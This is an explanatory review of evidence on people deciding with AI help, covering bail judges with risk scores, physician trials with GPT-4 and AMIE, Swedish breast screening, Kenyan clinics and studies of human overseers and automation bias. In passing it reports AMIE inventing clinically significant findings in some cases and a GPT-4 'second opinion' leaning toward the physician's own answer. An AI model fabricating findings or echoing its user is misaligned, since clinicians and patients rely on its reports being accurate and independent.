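Most participants in these experiments never found out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, a re-analysis first posted in December 2025, that this makes the 2024 result too pessimistic. A radiologist who uses the same software for years may learn that it is less accurate on a certain kind of scan, but someone who classifies thirty images in one session without seeing the correct answers has no way to learn this.

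A later review of all 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis recorded how each experiment worked. The typical experiment had a single session, no practice and about 30 cases. Participants learned the correct answer after deciding in only 10 of the 74 papers, and only three of those 10 tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online tasks.

Synergy was somewhat higher in the studies with feedback. The estimated difference in *g* was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. By the measure Berger and colleagues use, the data are only about 2.4 times as probable if feedback matters as if it doesn't, which is weak evidence. The contrast was sharper among studies in which the AI gave explanations:

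| Studies with AI explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | *g* = −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Feedback | 24 | *g* = 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

This could help explain why the 2024 synthesis found no overall benefit from explanations. People who see the outcomes can learn which explanations accompany wrong answers, but people who don't may find a fluent explanation of a wrong answer as convincing as any other.

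However, no study in the set randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The comparison is between studies by different researchers on different tasks, and one of the 10 studies supplied at least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. The result stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time, but they say that only an experiment that varies feedback can show that it causes the improvement.

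In three datasets that recorded every decision, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. This learning is useful, but it would naturally end with people agreeing with the AI, and the combination would then perform as well as the AI alone. To do better than that, people also have to learn where the AI is wrong.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the negative average as inevitable. It is less reassuring for courts, because bail judges get little feedback. Where outcomes are known quickly and reliably, an institution could easily show them to its staff and measure whether the staff's decisions improve.

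Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgements from a person and an AI. In those cases the person gives a judgement but doesn't decide how much weight it gets. So at least part of the loss in the experiments must come from people's choices about when to follow the AI's advice, rather than from their having nothing useful to contribute.

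Like laboratory studies, field trials often overlook how users change as they get used to an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed such changes. An effect measured in the first week may grow as users learn the tool's weaknesses, or vanish as they stop reading its alerts.

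### A judge with and without a score

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested advice to judges in real cases. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there can demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. In half the cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It contains scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, a flag for the risk of violent crime, and a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. A fixed formula produces the scores from the defendant's age and criminal history.

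In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge got a printout with the scores and the recommendation for even-numbered cases, but not for odd-numbered ones. The judge also had information that the PSA did not use. In every case there was a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the defence told the judge about the person's job, family and time in the area.

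*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,891 first arrests. In some cases the judge received a printout with the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and in the others the judge did not. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30%) without the printout and in 232 of 948 cases (24%) with it, according to a preprint of the same title (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). When the two differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher.

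The advice therefore had some influence. To test whether it made the decisions more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. The second, unnecessary bail, is requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly, because of the same selective-labels problem that Kleinberg and colleagues faced in New York.

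Random assignment gets around this problem. Apart from chance, both halves of the trial should have the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, as long as showing the judge the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or unnecessary bail. So if the share of correct signature bonds is one percentage point higher in one half, the share of unnecessary bail must be one point lower there, even though nobody knows which defendants account for the difference.

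The counts in Imai and colleagues, from an earlier release of the same trial's data, show how this works:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The first kind of error falls by 1.1 percentage points. Correct signature bonds rise by 0.7 points, so unnecessary bail falls by the same amount. Together that is about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases, but a simple calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of roughly seven either way. The published analysis, which uses slightly updated data and adjusts for the defendants' characteristics, also found no significant change in either kind of error. A trial of this size could have missed an improvement of a few points, so the result is stronger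 evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

### Estimating a trial arm that nobody ran

In Dane County, the PSA never decided a case by itself. But its recommendation exists for every case, so the researchers could work out limits on how well it would have done.

Where the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements matter. In the half of the trial without the printout, there were two kinds:

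- In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. The records show who went on to commit a crime, so they also show who was right.
- In 89 cases the judge demanded cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature bond.

Suppose that 65 of the 195 committed a new crime (the 65 is invented). The PSA would then have imposed unnecessary bail on the other 130. In the best case for the PSA, all 89 people in the second group would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, so the judge imposed unnecessary bail on 89 people and the PSA would have imposed it on 130 − 89 = 41 more. In the worst case, none of the judge's 89 bail decisions was unnecessary, and the difference is 130. The exact difference is unknown, but anywhere in this range the PSA would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than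 the judge.

The same figures don't show whether the PSA or the judge makes fewer errors overall. Among the 195 cases, the PSA is wrong 130 times and the judge 65 times, a difference of 65. The 89 unknown cases could shift that difference by up to 89 in either direction, so the PSA could make anywhere from 24 fewer errors than the judge to 154 more.

Data from the other half of the trial can narrow such a range. In that half, the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the PSA recommended them, so a smaller share of outcomes was unknown. Because the split was random, what the researchers learn about a type of defendant in one half also applies to the other.

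On the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge. If unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime, the judge is the better choice. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting they tried, from 0.01 to 100. In the preprint, they also reported more total errors for the PSA when the outcome was a missed court date or a violent crime.

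Part of the difference arises because the recommendation was stricter than the judge. It was for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge deciding without it required cash bail in 25%. A stricter policy will impose more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants equally well, and a county can change the strictness without changing the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with New York's judges at the same jail rate, which is a fairer test of prediction. The Dane County result is therefore evidence against this recommendation at this level of strictness, and doesn't contradict their result.

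The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and chose unnecessary bail more often. But it did not have the police account that the judge had read, and nobody had fitted it to outcomes, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model could do with the whole file.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the cases in which the PSA's advice would help. Their best rule shows the judge that advice only when both scores are fairly high and the flag for violence is set. Even this rule would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

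The trial does not quite fit the laboratory pattern. The experiments found synergy in situations like this one, where the judge was at least not clearly worse than the algorithm, yet the advice improved the judge's decisions little, if at all. This may be because the same judge handled cases with and without the printout. If the judge learned from the scores what to look for, decisions without them would also have improved, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Imai and colleagues found no sign of this, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

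A more ordinary explanation is that the PSA gave judges little useful new information. The accuracy analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Decisions again moved towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

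The researchers' best guess is that the scores sorted people poorly, since defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. They also think bail made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction could have helped the judge prevent misconduct only among that 5%.

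## What have trials with doctors shown?

The judges in Dane County received scores that sorted defendants poorly, so the scores could do little to improve their decisions. Doctors have had better advice. In one early trial, a language model scored far higher than doctors on written cases, yet doctors who could consult it did about as well as those who couldn't. Later trials with written cases found that doctors did better with AI support. In real care, a large Swedish trial found that AI-supported breast screening detected more cancers with much less reading by radiologists, but a Kenyan trial that gave clinicians a language model found no clear difference in patients' outcomes.

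### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians at the end of 2023 and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference works and search engines. Half could also consult GPT-4 through ChatGPT as they liked.

Each case gave a real patient's history, examination and test results. The physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Two doctors then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, giving points for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

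The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone, using a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

After adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 may therefore have made the physicians slightly worse or helped them by as much as 8 points, which would still have left them well short of the model's own score. Goh and colleagues estimate that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4 (interval 2 to 30), but this lead is also uncertain because it rests on three attempts at each of six cases.

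The researchers suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, and that training or ready-made prompts could help. But they didn't test either remedy, so the trial can't show why access to the model helped so little.

Siden, Kerman and colleagues later tested one possible cause in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (2025). The trial's researchers had given the model every case in full, while physicians could enter as much as they wanted. Siden and colleagues read the chat logs from this trial and a second one. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, and others pasted parts of it, summarised it or typed short queries as if into a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores.

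The physicians chose how to use the model, so the comparison could hide a benefit, for example if those who felt unsure were the most likely to paste in the whole case. But a physician who did so probably received something close to the model's own answer, which makes it more likely that the loss came from what physicians did with the answers.

### Treatment decisions and a second opinion

The second trial tested decisions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. A two-centimetre nodule found by chance on a lung scan may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only for repeat scans if the patient has little time to live. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians up to five such cases, again with or without GPT-4. The physicians saw each case in stages and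 couldn't change earlier answers. A panel of five experts had drawn up a list of acceptable answers for each case, and graders scored the responses against it without knowing which group each physician was in.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. But the graders gave points for good answers without deducting any for bad ones. A physician who listed ten sensible steps and three harmful ones would score higher than one who listed only eight sensible steps. Language models tend to write long answers, and Goh and colleagues accept that length alone could explain the gain.

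The third trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), changed how physicians and the model worked together. Seventy physicians worked on the same kind of diagnostic cases as in the first trial, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. Graders who didn't know where the answers came from scored them using the same scheme as in the first trial.

- In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and saw the model's opinion before they wrote their own.
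- In the AI-second group, they answered with ordinary reference works, then gave the model both the case and their answers. The model replied with its own opinion and a comparison of the two, and they kept or revised what they had written.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, free use of GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions (means) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
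| Diagnosis, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, AI second (means) | 75% | 82% | 90% |

(Everett and colleagues give the last AI-alone score as 90% in their abstract but 87% in their results.)

The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, before they consulted the model. Part of that group's gain could therefore come from looking at the case a second time, which may help even without AI. A second look doesn't explain the AI-first group's gain, although that group was compared with physicians who knew they could revise their answers later.

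Everett and colleagues also wanted the model to give its second opinion independently. They instructed it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but its analysis appeared to lean towards those answers. A second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first one's mistakes. A hospital could avoid the problem by running the model on the case before giving it the physician's view.

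In the second and third trials, physicians with AI did better than physicians without it and about as well as the model alone. This is augmentation without synergy, as in the pooled experiments. A better design can apparently recover most of what physicians lost in the first trial, but none of the three trials shows physicians improving on the model's answer to a written case.

### Real heart patients and simulated consultations

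Two trials from 2026 came somewhat closer to clinical practice. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), from Google and Stanford University, tested AMIE using the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. AMIE is an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Both could see the written reports and the original scans and heart tracings. The one with AMIE could also read AMIE's own assessment, which was based only on the written reports, and ask AMIE questions in a chat. Three specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

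The evaluators preferred the assessment made with AMIE for 50 patients and the one made without it for 35, and called the remaining 22 a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 14 of the 107 assessments made with AMIE and in 26 of the 107 made without it. Important content was missing from 19 of the assessments made with AMIE and from 40 of those made without it.

The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case, it described a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the reports, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it concluded that two measurements of the same heart contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. The cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had been treated between the two tests, so both measurements were right. AMIE didn't have the dates.

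In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with an AI-simulated patient instead of reading written cases. The patient answered only what they asked. In about half of the consultations, a second AI system listened and showed possible diagnoses and suggested questions on the screen during the conversation. Three family doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing whether the system's suggestions had been visible.

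The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). For the doctor's first choice alone, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the system because the doctors without it couldn't look anything up, although they could in an ordinary clinic. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the system.

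This study measured harm from bad advice by also recording the system's suggestions in consultations where the doctor couldn't see them. When the system's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled both them and the system. The advice therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and even this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

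### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence from real care comes from older image-reading software. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) sets out the results from the trial's three reports.

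The software first gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions by marking suspicious places for them to examine, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A radiologist read every woman's images, so the software never decided alone.

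The sorting cut the number of readings by 44%. For every 1,000 women, that means 1,120 readings instead of the 2,000 needed if each woman's images are read twice. Roughly 880 women would have one reader and 120 would have two. The saving is valuable because screening programmes are short of radiologists, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes.

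| Per 1,000 women | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

An interval cancer is one found between two screening rounds, either because the earlier screen missed it or because it was not yet large enough to see. If relying on the software had made radiologists careless, these cancers should have become more common. In the final report, their rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The fall could be due to chance, but the result makes a large increase unlikely. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

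The benefit of finding the extra cancers is harder to judge. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, and finding them earlier could help. Some may be cancers that would never have caused trouble. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment.

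*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That they were invasive counts in favour of a real benefit, but small tumours that haven't spread would also be expected with overdiagnosis. MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

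MASAI also can't show how much the sorting and the marks each contributed to the extra cancers found, because the AI group got both. Sorting by itself mostly removes a second reader, so the marks and the risk score probably account for much of the gain. The sorting has since improved. In the comparison of versions, the one used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%.

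Software also helps doctors find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths and in 40.4% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people got cancer. There is some evidence that doctors who get used to such software find fewer adenomas without it.

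This success may be partly because marks on an image are quick to check. A radiologist can judge a marked spot within seconds, whereas a physician who reads a suggestion that a patient may have a rare disease has to reconsider the whole case.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the tool checks the electronic notes in the background while the officer works and raises an alert if something looks wrong. The officer may ignore the alert.

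A team from Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in about 40,000 visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*). But fewer errors don't guarantee healthier patients, since many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does.

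Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, therefore followed the patients, enrolling 9,691 people at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, rather than the patients, to work with or without the tool, because an officer who switched back and forth might apply what they had learned from the tool when working without it. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

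Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Yet after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). These results point in opposite directions, which can happen when the groups are spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, for example, saw 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others. Invented numbers show the effect:

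| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

In this example, the AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but its interval includes the possibility of no effect. Agweyu and colleagues convert this interval to a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, and the trial can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

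In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Some of this improvement may be in the writing rather than the care, since the tool comments on the notes. The researchers found no difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

Some of the possible benefit may have been lost because officers often did not fully follow the advice that came with the alerts. Experts reviewed the advice for 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated it at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response to the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

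Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public about a child with a heart murmur whom she referred to a specialist because of the tool. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A child with such a condition could easily seem well two weeks after a clinician missed it, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success. We can't tell from one story how often this happens.

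### Should the doctor step aside?

On the six written cases, the model alone scored 92% and physicians using the model scored 76%. For those cases and that scoring scheme, it is fair to conclude that physicians should leave the diagnosis to the model. Goh and colleagues nevertheless warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician, chiefly because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the cases.

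In the written cases, somebody had already asked the patient the right questions, examined the right part of the body and written down what mattered. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time when it has the decisive finding and 40% of the time when it doesn't. It will score 90% on written cases that always include the finding. If it obtains the finding from only 70% of real patients, it will be right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% of cases. Doctors also miss findings, so they wouldn't necessarily do better. But whichever does better on written cases may do worse in a clinic if the other is better at getting the information. AMIE made this kind of mistake with the two heart measurements because it lacked the dates that would have explained the difference.

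The Kenyan trial is a second reason for caution, because experts rated the notes and plans more highly but the patients did not clearly do better. A 16-point lead on a scoring scheme may likewise correspond to a much smaller difference in health, or none that a trial of ordinary size could detect.

These trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are well behind the best models of October 2026. A newer model would probably do better on the same cases. Physicians would then find it even harder to add anything to its answers, but the model still couldn't use a clinical finding that nobody had obtained.

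Newer systems can obtain some of these findings themselves. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used it by themselves than for those who didn't use it, and just as short for patients who used it with help from staff.

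The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in about two-thirds of cases. In most of the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare, and outright disagreement was rare. Tao and colleagues found no detectable change in the specialists' decisions. This is reassuring for anyone worried that doctors will copy the chatbot, but it also means the trial offers no evidence of better decisions.

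*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AMIE handled 100 simulated patients over several visits. Specialists judged its treatment reasoning to be at least about as good as that of 21 primary care doctors. AMIE also performed well in another study, of 105 simulated consultations that included images and documents.

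So the objection that a person has prepared the case is weaker than it was in 2024, at least for what a patient can type, say or photograph. It still applies to physical examinations and to anything a patient doesn't think to mention but a doctor in the room might notice. Simulated patients may also be easier to interview than real patients who are frightened or confused.

Neither MASAI nor the trials in Kenya and China had a group of patients whom the software diagnosed and treated by itself, so they can't show whether removing the clinician would have helped or harmed patients. Researchers have tested AI-alone decisions directly in eye screening, because the software needs only a photograph. A similar trial of general consultations would probably keep a doctor on hand to stop dangerous mistakes, and patients' safety would then depend partly on whether that doctor noticed them.

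## Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human overseers catch some of the machine's errors but miss many, and they also reverse some correct decisions. Most bail judges in one American city made outcomes worse by overruling an algorithm. Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania, however, coped fairly well when a software fault gave them wrong scores. The newest evidence, on people who approve the actions of AI agents, is discouraging.

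### How rarely must an overseer be wrong?

The formula from the clinic example applies to any overseer of yes-or-no decisions. The overseer corrects a share *c* of the system's errors and wrongly reverses a share *s* of its correct decisions. When the system's accuracy is *a*, oversight improves on it only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

Take an overseer who catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses one correct decision in twenty, so that *c* is ten times *s*. Over 10,000 decisions, the results depend heavily on the system:

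| System's accuracy | *c*/*s* must exceed | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50 | 495 | 545 |

A person with the same habits cuts the worst system's errors by 30% and the middle one's by 5%, but makes the best one's errors more than five times as common. With the system that is right 99% of the time, even someone who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly reversed more than about 1% of the correct decisions.

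In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides help only if more than half of them are right. An institution that learns the outcomes can check this from a sample of overrides, without working out *a*, *c* or *s*.

As systems improve, overseers should require stronger reasons before they step in. They may do this without being told, because people tend to stop objecting to a system that is nearly always right. But overseers who object less often may also catch fewer errors.

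All errors count equally in the table. If missing one of the machine's errors is *k* times as bad as reversing a correct decision, *c*/*s* only has to exceed *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *k*. For the 99% system and a *k* of 50, the threshold falls from 99 to about 2, and the overseer in the table is well above it. A reviewer who raises many false alarms can therefore be useful where a missed error would be a disaster.

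### Judges who overrule the algorithm

In Dane County, the judge's decisions were not clearly worse than the algorithm's recommendations. A larger study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), had a less favourable result for other judges. It examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They overruled 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

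A judge may overrule an algorithm because she is more lenient or because she thinks its prediction about the defendant is wrong. To separate the two reasons, the researchers estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same share of people as each judge did, starting with those at lowest risk. If a judge differed from the algorithm only in leniency, the actual number among the defendants she released would match this estimate.

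On average, the judges' releases led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About six judges, a tenth of the total, did better than the algorithm. The rest did worse, and nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better to pick their overrides at random.

These figures depend on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers based this estimate on the chance assignment of cases to judges, and several ways of calculating it gave similar results. Without that estimate, the records would be compatible with anything from none to 98% of the judges doing worse. I trust the finding that most judges lost accuracy by overruling more than I trust the exact share.

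The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others and similar politics, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The main difference was in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After handling a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

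A few judges were finding Meehl's "broken legs", the rare, decisive facts that a formula leaves out, while most were reacting to facts that only seemed decisive. A court couldn't have identified the better judges by seniority and would have had to check how their overrides turned out.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that shows them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that authorities will later remove the child from home or receive another report. If the score for removal risk is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

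A software fault then fed the tool wrong data about some families, often a zero where there should have been a record. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared the workers' decisions with the original and recalculated scores.

When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory flag, they investigated about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared. The later visits suggest that they chose well. In the 11 to 15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for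 15% of the other investigated families.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that showed the mandatory flag by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that showed it.

The workers could have produced this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong, simply by ignoring the scores and judging from the telephone call. But the share of cases in the mandatory range that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived, so they didn't ignore the scores altogether. They seem to have given the scores some weight and kept using what they knew from elsewhere.

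That helps to explain why the screeners look so much better than the judges. The fault affected the tool's inputs, but the screeners could still see the correct records and had heard the call. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The judges were trying to forecast better than an algorithm that was working properly, which is harder than noticing that a family has a history the score doesn't reflect. The study also uses the tool's corrected score as its main standard, so it can't show that the screeners would improve on a tool without the fault.

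### Accepting a wrong answer

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or lack of an alarm instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. Much of the early research was about pilots in highly automated cockpits.

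Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested for errors of commission with a chatbot. At the Wharton School, they gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

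A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

| Situation | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

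Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the answers it gave them were wrong.

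The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it gave wrong answers is a fairer measure. People consulted the chatbot about half the time, so its wrong answers probably lowered their accuracy by around 27 percentage points when they did.

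The override formula also applies to these figures. Participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers, but some will have replaced one wrong answer with another, so *c* is at most 0.202, while *s* is 0.073. The ratio *c*/*s* is therefore at most 2.8, so this kind of review can improve a system only if the system is right less than about 73% of the time. If people reviewed a chatbot with 90% accuracy in the same way, the final answers would be right about 85% of the time.

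In a third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Seeing the outcomes evidently doesn't teach people right away when to distrust an AI, though a few puzzles may be too few to learn from.

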